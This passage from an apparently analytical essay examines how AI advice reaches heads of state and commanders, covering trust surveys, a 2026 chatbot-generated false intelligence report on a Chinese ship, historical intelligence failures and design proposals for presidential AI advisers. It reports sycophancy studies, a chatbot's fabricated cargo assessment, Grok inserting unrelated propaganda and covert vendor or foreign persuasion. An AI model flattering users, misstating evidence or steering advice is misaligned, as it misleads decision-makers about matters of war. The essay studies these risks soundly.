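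A separate experiment at the same two colleges, reported in Lushenko (2023), *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, did vary the level of decision. Four groups of officers read about AI in either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and a fifth group read a version that specified neither. Officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and their average trust was then 18.8 per cent lower than in the fifth group. When humans oversaw the strategic AI, trust was 10.5 per cent lower, although one of Lushenko's two statistical tests did not confirm that drop.

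Strategic AI under human oversight is the closest of the four kinds of AI warfare to a leader consulting a chatbot, because the AI predicts the enemy's moves or proposes a strategy and people decide. The officers were a little wary of it, but they may use it anyway. When AI made tactical decisions under machine oversight, officers supported its adoption significantly more than they trusted it, and Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept kinds of warfare they dislike. A general could feel similarly obliged to accept an AI adviser that his government has bought and his rivals are using.

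### Why a leader might defer more

None of these experiments reproduced the pressures of high office. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey could not imitate the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that exhausted and overloaded commanders will lean on mental shortcuts, and that a quick, confident answer from AI is an ideal one. The Army War College's developers present the same quality as an advantage, contrasting options from "fatigued staff officers" with those of an "untiring, unwavering advisor" in War Room. But a general may learn how uncertain the options are from a tired officer's hesitation, and would lose that information with an adviser that never wavers.

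AI can also increase the pressure it is supposed to relieve. Kahn and colleagues write that US commanders in the war against Iran reportedly used the Maven targeting system to get information for decisions in minutes instead of hours or days. Before that war, an Army corps using Maven needed twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had required more than two thousand in Iraq. If decisions arrive faster and pass through fewer people, a senior commander has less time to think about each one and fewer subordinates who might notice a mistake.

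Colleagues may also speak up less when a machine has already given an answer. Hay cites NASA experiments in which some flight crews had electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less among themselves before deciding. The result may not fully apply to a cabinet, since ministers have political reasons to argue with each other that flight crews lack. But it weakens the assumption that advisers will catch what a leader misses, because they may see the AI system's advice too.

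Leaders also have to make decisions on subjects they barely know. A finance minister who becomes prime minister may face a nuclear dispute within weeks, and there she may resemble the public in Logg's study more than the professionals. Kahn and colleagues suggest that officers who understand their own limits may rely too much on systems that promise greater accuracy. An essay in War on the Rocks imagines commanders carrying out an advanced system's "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". However, Logg's professionals relied little on advice overall, even though two of the four questions, on the man's weight and on Tesla, were outside their field. A leader's confidence in one subject may carry over to others where it is not justified.

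Fear of blame gives leaders another reason to accept a machine's advice. Hay argues that an officer who follows his own intuition and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed an AI recommendation can claim to have used the best tool available. Hay's argument is not based on data about commanders. Fear of blame could also make leaders less likely to defer, since Lushenko expects that those who went to war on a machine's advice and failed could face censure or lose their jobs. He also found that officers trusted AI more if they favoured congressional approval of its use, and suggests that such approval may protect commanders when things go wrong. That result is statistically weak, but it makes sense that officers would rather rely on an elected body's approval than on a machine's recommendation to protect them from blame.

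The incentive probably affects staff more than heads of government. An aide can defend a bad memo by saying that the approved system produced the estimate, and her superiors may accept that. A president who said the same about a war would be admitting that he had let a machine make a judgement voters elected him to make himself. He also cannot cite the advice in his defence if he has kept it secret.

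### Executives and ChatGPT

An experiment with executives offers the most direct evidence that seniority does not protect people from a chatbot's influence. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders described it in the Harvard Business Review in 2025. They showed more than 300 managers and executives Nvidia's recent share price and asked them to predict the price a month later. Some then discussed their forecasts with one another, others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the peer groups, who became more cautious.

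Logg's professionals barely changed their estimates, but these executives did. This may be because the executives had a conversation with a system that gave reasons, whereas the professionals saw a single number. Most executives are also not stock analysts, so they may have been willing to revise their first estimates. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

The accuracy result is weaker evidence than the change in confidence, because one company's share price over a month is largely unpredictable, and optimists would have looked like better forecasters if the shares had risen more. The rise in confidence is worrying however the price moved, because a chatbot could not have had enough information about next month's price to justify it. For a leader, the caution of the peer groups may matter just as much. A president who spends half an hour with a chatbot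 instead of with sceptical colleagues adds a source of error and loses a check on his own enthusiasm.

### From officers and executives to heads of state

Joshua Kertzer concluded in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) that political scientists exaggerate how differently political elites and the public make decisions. He compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both groups. He also examined four decades of foreign policy surveys and found that many gaps in attitudes came from the demographic makeup of the elite, such as age, sex and education, rather than from special expertise.

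Kertzer's work is a good reason not to dismiss an experiment just because its participants were ordinary people. If confidence makes students discount advice, it probably does the same to ministers. But two groups can respond similarly to a change in the scenario and still differ in how much they rely on a system. Both may rely on it more after hearing that it is well tested, while one relies on it twice as much as the other throughout. The comparison of West Point cadets with civilians found about a twofold gap in how often they followed wrong advice. Kertzer's elites were also rarely heads of government, and the experiments he compared were not about advice from machines.

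For heads of state, *Algorithms and Influence* is closest in subject, because its participants were experts deciding whether to use force in a crisis. Logg's study of professionals comes next, because they forecast political events and researchers measured how much they changed their forecasts. Both studies suggest that senior leaders would defer less. The study of executives, who held more senior positions and used a real chatbot, suggests they would defer more. Lushenko's officers are closest to high command, but he asked what they would trust without observing whether they followed it.

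The most likely explanation for these conflicting results is that leaders resist AI advice on questions where they already hold a firm opinion and are more open to it elsewhere. Andropov's fixed suspicions and McNamara's dismissal of the war games fit the claim about resistance, but the claim that leaders are more open elsewhere is largely a guess. Researchers could test it by putting former ministers and retired commanders through a simulated crisis on an unfamiliar subject, giving only some of them a chatbot, and planting errors in its answers. They would also need to give participants a staff, to cover AI advice that reaches a leader through aides.

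## How does an AI error reach a leader as fact?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The incident is the clearest public case of an AI error moving up a chain of command as ordinary intelligence.

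The account comes from anonymous sources, and some parts have more support than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War With China* (2026) reproduces the key passages from CNN. Four people told CNN that the military planned to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that source's guess, since China might have fought over a boarding or only protested.

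CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying and did not specify where it was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Without knowing the cargo, outsiders can't judge how bad the chatbot's mistake was. Many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses, and a specialist might also be unsure about them. The Pentagon did not reply to CNN. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) reports that an official later told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning". Three senators have demanded investigations into the military's reported AI failures, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), so more facts may come out.

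### Where someone could have stopped it

The information came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and concerned the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached the wrong conclusion, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026). The analyst had the best chance of catching the mistake, and could have done so by asking which item on the manifest was supposed to be a weapons component and showing that item to someone who knows how such weapons are built.

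Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. The analyst acted on wrong advice, which is a commission error. Automation bias is the likely explanation, but it is unclear what the analyst checked, how reliable the chatbot had been on earlier questions, or whether anything in the files contradicted its advice.

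The analyst also used AI to write up the chatbot's conclusion as an ordinary intelligence report. An author who writes up a finding by hand has to state where each claim comes from, and may notice that one has no source. The familiar format also apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). It isn't publicly known whether a supervisor read the report before the analyst sent it out, but one who saw only the finished text might not have caught the error.

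Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to board the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They could have asked to see the evidence first, but commanders routinely act on official reports, and a ship that may be carrying weapons parts will keep sailing while they check.

Officials caught the error in a last check of the report before anyone boarded the ship, and they called off the operation. Why they checked is also unknown. If the military always re-examines the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the check would probably catch the next error too, but it might not if this one was caught only because one officer happened to be suspicious.

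### Uncertainty absorption

James March and Herbert Simon called the general problem uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958), a founding work on how organisations make decisions. It happens when people draw inferences from a body of evidence and "the inferences, instead of the evidence itself, are then communicated". The recipient can check whether the message is consistent with itself and with other messages, but she cannot weigh the evidence behind it and mostly has to trust whoever edited it.

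Suppose a conclusion depends on three inferences, each made at a different level of an organisation and each 80 per cent likely to be right if the earlier ones are. The conclusion then has about a 51 per cent chance of being right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If staff at each level treat the previous inference as settled and report only their own doubt, the leader hears that the conclusion is 80 per cent likely to be right. If staff at the last level leave out their doubt too, she hears the conclusion stated as fact.

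Organisations can't avoid condensing information before it reaches their leaders. A president has no time to read every intercept, and an intelligence service exists partly so that he doesn't need to. Condensing does harm when someone leaves out a doubt that would have changed the decision.

News coverage of the Chinese ship shows how easily this happens. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributes the reports of a boarding party and airborne aircraft to all four of CNN's sources, although CNN had only two sources for each. ynet's version is shorter and reads better, but someone who saw only that version would think the evidence was stronger than it was.

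### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for senior officials and Congress. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found neither stockpiles of such weapons nor a revived nuclear programme. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2004) examined the error in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, as did a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (2005) in its *Report to the President of the United States*.

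The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi in Germany codenamed Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Department, which circulated almost 100 reports without establishing whether he was reliable. American officers had almost no direct access to him. Some at the CIA came to doubt him, but Secretary of State Colin Powell didn't know this when he described the laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The presidential commission concluded that Curveball had made the story up. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also warned in May 2002 that a second source was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his earlier reporting, and analysts used it in that October's intelligence estimate.

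Doubts about the nuclear programme did reach the estimate, which included two dissents. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that most agencies thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and also saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

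A few days later the agencies released a public version. It mentioned that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes, but not that these included the government's centrifuge experts. The agencies also deleted phrases such as "we judge" and an admission that they had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile. The Senate committee criticised these changes for making the judgements look firmer than they were.

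President George W. Bush had access to the full estimate, but White House officials told the Washington Post in July 2003 that neither he nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read all of it. Bush may still have known about the dispute over the tubes, though if he did, it made little difference. The journalist Murray Waas reported in 2006 that a one-page summary for the president had mentioned the dispute.

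The presidential commission found his daily intelligence briefings more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate, and thought that their repetition gave the impression of "many corroborating reports where in fact there were very few sources". The Senate committee described a related fault, which it called layering. Analysts built new assessments on old ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments", and so came to assume what had been only probable in earlier documents.

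Neither inquiry showed that better caveats would have prevented the war. The presidential commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, and Bush and his advisers had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein.

### Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. The following April, a state commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, reported that military intelligence had received many warning signs and explained them away. Intelligence analysts shared an assumption, later known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and disable its air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Egypt did not have the aircraft, so the analysts took the troops massing along the Suez Canal for an exercise.

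The assumption had been reasonable because, as the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph explains in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), it came from good intelligence about the thinking of Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat. But Sadat decided in late 1972 to fight without the aircraft. An earlier alarm, in the spring of 1973, also misled the Israelis. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had played it down. The army took costly precautions anyway and no attack came, so Zeira looked more reliable than he was.

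Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers in the first days of October arguing that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass them on to headquarters. Military intelligence was telling Prime Minister Golda Meir that war was unlikely. Before dawn on 6 October, a spy's warning finally convinced Israel's leaders that war would begin that evening, but it began at about two in the afternoon.

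The failure over Iraq was different, because American officials received a conclusion without enough of the doubts about it. Israeli leaders knew many of the facts, including the Egyptian build-up, but they received them with a reassuring explanation and never saw the analysis that challenged it.

Israel's leaders may also have taken a lack of warnings from their special listening devices in Egypt as a sign that nothing was happening. Bar-Joseph argues that Zeira let his superiors believe the devices were on when most of the time they were off. A leader who relies on AI to sort incoming reports could make the same omission error if nobody tells her what the system doesn't cover.

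### What does AI add?

The Iraqi and Israeli failures needed no AI, but AI could make such failures more frequent and harder to trace.

A language model can write a fluent conclusion without showing what it is based on. In the ship case, the chatbot drew on intercepts and on public material that anyone might have written. An analyst who reads both will usually remember which claims came from which. If a model does the reading and the analyst keeps only its answer, that knowledge may be lost before anyone writes the first report. The KGB reports that left out a British newspaper as their source misled readers in Moscow, but the officer in London still knew where he had read the story.

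AI also makes reports faster to write, but checking them carefully still takes time. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," as Ornedo recounts. Suppose an office produces 20 reports a day with errors in 10 per cent of them, and its reviewers can examine all 20, so they have a chance to catch both bad reports. With AI, the office produces 100 reports a day and only 5 per cent contain errors, but the reviewers can still examine only 20. On average, four bad reports a day now go out unexamined, even though the error rate has halved.

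OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes how Marines on a Pacific deployment have already used generative AI to sort foreign intelligence and alert their superiors to possible threats. A Defense Department official told the Daily Beast that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day. At that volume, reviewers have to choose which reports to examine, and they have little reason to choose one that is well written.

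Summarising is the most direct way for AI to make a tentative claim look certain. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested whether ten language models' summaries of scientific papers claimed more than the originals, for example by turning "the treatment worked in this trial" into "the treatment works". The odds of such an overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. Most of the models overgeneralised even when asked to be accurate. The models are now old and intelligence reports are not scientific papers, so the figure may not hold for current systems in government. But an analyst may use AI to write a report, an aide to condense it into a memo, and a minister's office to condense the memo again, so even a small tendency to drop qualifications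 could add up.

When a model cuts a doubt from a document that nobody has read in full, no one in the office knows the doubt was there, whereas a human editor who cut it might remember it and mention it if the minister asked. A model could also help staff recover the doubt by comparing the memo with the original reports and listing every qualification that was dropped, but only if someone has kept the originals and thinks to ask for the comparison.

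### One model, many offices

Leaders often treat agreement between offices as confirmation. Suppose the foreign ministry and the defence staff are each wrong about a certain kind of question 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1 per cent of the time, so their agreement is strong evidence. But if both accept the answer of the same model, and that model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, both will be wrong 10 per cent of the time. The second office's agreement then adds no evidence, though it may still make the leader more confident.

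Using different models helps less than it might seem. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared the answers of hundreds of models on standard tests. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them. Test questions have a fixed list of answers, which makes agreement more likely than on an open question about a ship's cargo. Still, a second model is a weaker check than a second analyst who has worked from the documents.

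The US government does not depend on one AI supplier. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, sent by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in July 2026, names eight companies whose technology the Pentagon plans to use on classified networks, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Some of the eight, such as Oracle, mainly provide computing services, so there are fewer independent models than companies. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, an analyst who checks an official chatbot's answer against a commercial one may be asking nearly the same model twice.

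CNN's sources complained that different parts of the government use different AI tools and have no single standard for verifying their output. The lack of a standard is a weakness, but the variety of tools is probably an advantage, because a mistake in one system used by every office would spread further, even though a single system would make verification easier to organise. The Agranat commission dealt with a similar problem among human analysts. Military intelligence had been almost the only body in Israel that assessed the risk of war, and the commission recommended that the foreign ministry and the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, build up their own research. Separate research would not help much if the new offices used the same AI model as military intelligence.

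In 1973, people such as Siman-Tov could identify the shared assumption and argue against it. If a model tends to interpret troop movements as exercises, every office that uses it may favor that interpretation without anyone having proposed it. The officers most likely to notice this tendency may also change how they work. Researchers quoted by Defense One (2026) warn that experienced analysts could lose the incentive to use the intuitive methods that catch rare exceptions.

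### Weren't there always bad analysts?

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who co-wrote the work on the Sigma war games, told Keating that the ship story was all too believable. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she said. Such officers don't tell their colleagues how uncertain their data are, or even ask where the data came from. On this view, a careless analyst would have misread the manifest even without the chatbot.

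The history partly supports her. Curveball's story circulated for about three years before the invasion of Iraq, while officials stopped the chatbot's error before anyone boarded the ship. Old data can also do harm with or without AI. Keating writes that outdated targeting data probably led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that the AI system's role is still in question. Investigators who blamed AI for every such failure would miss the supervisors who didn't ask for sources and the commanders who didn't ask for evidence.

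But Schneider also said that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and that users see much less of where the data come from. Without a chatbot, a careless analyst would have had to search the intercepts, find a reason to connect the cargo with nuclear weapons and write up the case. Many would have given up or produced a visibly thin report, which would have warned readers that the work was poor. AI can remove that warning. Good analysts are also at risk, because months of reliable results give them a sensible reason to check the tool less.

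It is unclear whether AI has increased the number of false reports. One of CNN's sources said that this kind of error was not isolated, but nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports the agencies produce or how many contain serious mistakes. The error rate for reports written without AI is also unknown. An inspector could randomly sample both kinds of report, trace each claim back to its evidence and compare the results. The comparison would have to count missed threats as well as false warnings, because AI might cause more false alarms but also find a real threat that people would have overlooked.

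### Relying on AI without knowing it

The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship were relying on a chatbot, but as far as anyone has disclosed, they thought they were relying on an analyst. This required them to trust their own intelligence staff, as commanders normally do, but not to trust AI.

Suppose 90 per cent of the reports people write themselves on a subject are right, but only 70 per cent of those that rest on an unchecked AI answer are. If one report in five rests on such an answer, 86 per cent are right overall. A leader who has learned from experience to give every report 86 per cent confidence is well calibrated on average, but her confidence is 16 points too high for the AI-based reports and 4 points too low for the others. More experience won't correct this unless she can tell the two kinds of report apart.

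A leader who tries to check an AI-assisted report may still miss its errors. If she asks for a second opinion, the second office may consult the same model. If she asks a chatbot herself, it may repeat the original mistake. Her own research would then seem to confirm the official report, and she would have good reason to feel sure unless someone told her that both came from one model.

Hidden AI use nearly led the commanders to act on bad advice, but it can also lead to under-reliance. If AI-assisted reports on some subject became more accurate than the rest, a leader who couldn't identify them would give them too little weight.

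## Does AI advice confirm what a leader already believes?

AI advice probably often confirms what a leader already believes. Companies train chatbots partly on what people approve of, and people tend to approve of being told they are right. Automation bias gives a machine too much influence over a decision, whereas confirmation may leave the decision unchanged and only make the leader surer of it, which is harder for others to notice.

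### How a chatbot learns to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It comes at least partly from training. After a language model learns to predict text, its developer collects people's preferences between pairs of answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This makes the model more accurate if people prefer accurate answers, but it also makes the model more likely to agree with users if people even slightly prefer answers that match their own opinions. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose in such comparisons.

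In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users too much. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

The wording of a question can also lead a model to give the expected answer, even if the model has no tendency to flatter. A prime minister who asks why a rival is bluffing will get reasons to think it is. President Lee's critics worded their questions to Gemini differently than he had, and so got less welcome answers. Better training would not fully solve this problem, because a model is supposed to answer the question it receives. Neutral wording may not be enough either, because many chatbots draw on earlier conversations, and one that a leader has used for months may already have plenty of evidence of his opinions.

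### How often do models give way?

In *SycEval*, Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed their answers. They classed 58 per cent of cases as sycophantic, but in most of these the model changed to a correct answer. It changed to a wrong one in only about 15 per cent of all cases. A leader should want an adviser to give way to a good objection, so the 15 per cent figure is the better measure of harm.

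*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics, which are closer to a leader's questions. The experiments involved 3,285 people, four models and four topics. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with people made their views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the challenging one highly biased. The researchers traced the change in people's views mainly to a one-sided choice of facts, while flattery mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. Accurate but one-sided facts could therefore still sway a leader who dislikes compliments.

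These experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and the GPT-4o episode shows that sycophancy can change a lot from one version to the next. Researchers also instructed some of the chatbots to agree, so the experiments are better evidence of how agreement affects people than of how often an ordinary chatbot agrees.

Models are harder to test on strategic questions because nobody knows the correct answers. A tester could get around this by telling a model that the user favours a blockade, asking for the risk of war, and then repeating the question for a user who opposes one. The user's preference is not evidence of how the adversary will react, so the estimate should stay the same. The recommendation might reasonably change, since it depends on what the user values.

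### Assumptions that look like analysis

In a TIME essay, *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) sees a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". This appearance of objectivity matters because a president can allow for an aide's loyalty when the aide agrees with him, but he may not think of a chatbot as loyal to anyone. Rathje's participants similarly mistook the agreeable chatbot for an unbiased one.

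A leader who mistakes a chatbot's flattery for impartial advice can become far too confident. Suppose a prime minister thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival is bluffing, and her chatbot can detect that view. If the rival is bluffing, the chatbot agrees with her 90 per cent of the time. If the rival is serious, it still agrees 70 per cent of the time. Its agreement should therefore raise her estimate only to about 66 per cent, but if she believes it is impartial and right nine times in ten, she will raise her estimate to 93 per cent. The chatbot's disagreement would be stronger evidence than its agreement, and should lower her estimate to 33 per cent.

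Asking a chatbot for sources helps only partly. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its governance, answered a journalist's questions about Lee's use of Gemini. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) points out that the sources a chatbot cites need not be the data that produced its answer. A reader can still check whether those sources support the claim, but this takes time and doesn't reveal which sources the chatbot left out. The selection can be one-sided even if every source in it is sound.

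### The opposite-answer test

One question helps to separate confirmation from automation bias: would the leader have acted differently if the system had given the opposite answer?

If a different answer from the AI would have changed a leader's decision, the answer influenced her, whether or not it should have. If she would have done the same thing anyway, she was using the system for reassurance or to persuade others. Lee is a fairly clear example of the latter, since he had already defended his plan in cabinet. If Gemini's answer had contradicted the plan, he probably wouldn't have posted it.

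Reassurance can still do damage, because a leader who feels surer may cancel a second briefing or stick with a failing plan for longer. The test should therefore cover when and how she would have acted, as well as whether she would have acted at all.

The two problems can also occur together. A prime minister might be ready to drop a plan as soon as her chatbot objects, but the chatbot is so agreeable that it never does. She relies on it heavily, yet she would look like someone who only wants confirmation, because every answer matches her plans. A franker model would change her decisions, but it would change very little for a leader who ignores objections.

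Few people have asked decision-makers this question. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article for the legal website Lawfare, cites a report by the software company SAP that 44 per cent of senior executives would override a decision they had already planned to make on the basis of AI insights. SAP sells AI products, and the executives were predicting their own behaviour. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine had wrongly predicted how they would treat a computer's warning. Still, the figure suggests that many executives are not embarrassed to change their minds because of AI advice.

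### What the test would need in Trump's case

We can't tell whether Grok only confirmed what Trump already believed about capturing Maduro without knowing what he would have done if it had predicted that most Venezuelans would resist. The public evidence is consistent with him either going ahead or holding back, since he was already striking Venezuelan boats but did not order the capture until the following month.

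The House Democrats who want the chatbot records preserved also asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November, The Korea Times reported. A full transcript could show whether Trump revealed his own view before asking, whether he asked what might go wrong, and whether he rephrased a question after an unwelcome reply. Dated planning papers could show how far preparations had gone by the time he consulted the chatbot. If they proved that he had already made a firm decision, they would nearly settle whether a different answer would have changed it. Otherwise investigators would have to infer how he would have reacted.

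We also cannot tell whether Grok's answer was sycophantic. People did celebrate in the streets, and an answer can be both pleasing and true. If xAI has kept that version of Grok, researchers could ask it the same question many times, with and without hints about what the user hoped to hear. That would show how Grok tends to respond, but it would not tell us about Trump's habits. The problem is general, and AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes its own extreme example of such influence as "admittedly unprovable".

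### Don't human advisers flatter too?

Human advisers flattered leaders long before chatbots existed, and some close advisers echo a leader's views much as a model tuned to its user does. RealClearBooks' *The A.I. Mind Meld* (2025) recalls a profile of Ben Rhodes, a foreign policy adviser to President Barack Obama. Colleagues said the two men had achieved a "mind meld", and Rhodes admitted that it was sometimes hard to tell "where I begin and Obama ends". Fear can have the same result without any closeness. The KGB's London officers reported signs of a war they did not expect because they were afraid of displeasing headquarters.

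An AI model has no career to protect, so it could be franker than a human adviser. It also belongs to no faction, whereas a president has reason to wonder whether a minister who objects is working for a rival. After winning many political fights, he may also trust his own instincts over the minister's. He can ask a chatbot at any hour for the best case against his plan, without a colleague finding out that he has doubts.

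If customers like agreement, the company that makes an AI model has a commercial reason to supply it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The people compared with the models were not a leader's deferential advisers, who might have agreed as often as the models did. The results still undermine the idea that a model will be frank simply because nobody can sack it.

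A leader can also switch chatbots in a minute, whereas dismissing a foreign secretary causes headlines. A president who tries three models and keeps the most congenial has selected for flattery, even if no developer trained for it. Human advisers can also make their disagreement harder to ignore by objecting in front of colleagues or resigning. In Bryson's view, the more powerful a person's decisions are, the more important it is to surround that person with people who hold the power to account. No colleagues witness a private chat with a model, though a government could organise dissent around it.

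A model can give a leader frank advice, but only if its developer trains it for accuracy even when users would prefer agreement, and the leader asks questions that allow an unwelcome answer. Leaders who ask such questions probably already get honest advice from people.

### An adviser that learns the president's mind

Some proposals would make agreement with the president a design goal. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whose lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) appeared in Lawfare, expects AI to help presidents control a bureaucracy too large for one person to supervise. He explained how in an interview with Jack Goldsmith, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A developer would train a system on the president's speeches and posts, giving recent ones more weight. White House staff would then show the president samples of the system's decisions and feed his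 reactions back into it. Officials would have to clear their own decisions with this "oracle".

The system's task is to predict what the president wants, so it is accurate when it agrees with him, but it might still predict wrongly. Goldsmith asked how such a system would have handled a second strike on a Venezuelan boat, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein replied that Trump's preferences are unstable, and guessed that he would have favoured the strike as long as it caused him no trouble. An official could not reliably predict such trouble from any collection of past speeches.

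DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the bigger change will come from sending information up to the president. He imagines a "Presidential Model" in the Oval Office that draws on separate AI agents. These might mirror the cabinet, with one each for State, Defense and the Treasury, or divide the work by function, with one for briefings and another for challenging plans. Keeping the agents separate would help contain errors, since a fact invented by the briefing agent would not necessarily reach the others. As an example, he pictures President Kennedy consulting such a system during the Cuban missile crisis after hearing from his advisers. DiNapoli thinks something like the Presidential Model is inevitable, and warns that sycophancy could create "a dangerous echo chamber at the highest level of government".

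Separate agents would protect against that echo chamber only if they learned from different feedback. If developers trained them all on which answers the president liked, the State and Defense agents and the agent that challenges plans would drift towards the same opinions. The president might then reasonably take their agreement with him as evidence that he was right.

The two designs would be worse together. Suppose officials clear their memos with an oracle that predicts the president's views, and the Presidential Model then uses those memos to advise him. His preferences would have shaped the evidence before the model received it. Even if the model's advice were free of flattery, it would be based on memos in which the departments seemed to agree with him. Goldsmith raised a related worry, that deliberation between agencies teaches a government things the president didn't know. Rozenshtein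 answered that whether government needs that deliberation is an empirical question. Testing it on decisions about war would risk serious harm.

DiNapoli also asks whether the US Constitution requires a president to keep exercising independent judgement. Deferring too much to AI could breach such a duty. But a president whose AI advice always matched his own opinion would appear to fulfil it, since every decision would match that opinion too.

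### Influence by a vendor or a foreign state

Whoever controls a leader's chatbot might want to promote their own views. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). The problem with those answers was obvious, but a slight bias in a reply about sanctions or arms sales would be much harder to spot. The Democrats who wrote to the White House warned that AI-generated answers could be manipulated and asked whether outside companies could gain access to the president's conversations.

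Velez and colleagues argue that independent audits could catch covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Audits are a good safeguard for a product with millions of users, but a weaker one for a version that runs only on a government network, where outside auditors can't send test questions. They are weaker still if someone changes the answers for a single user.

A foreign state could influence a chatbot's advice without controlling the model, by publishing material for the chatbot to find when it searches the web. Velez and colleagues suggest that biased sources might have a larger effect than the instructions they tested. If the state could also read a president's chats, it would learn what he already believed. Confirming a false belief is likely to be easier than planting a new one, because a leader has little reason to investigate a report that supports what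 he already believes.

### How far could an adviser move a leader?

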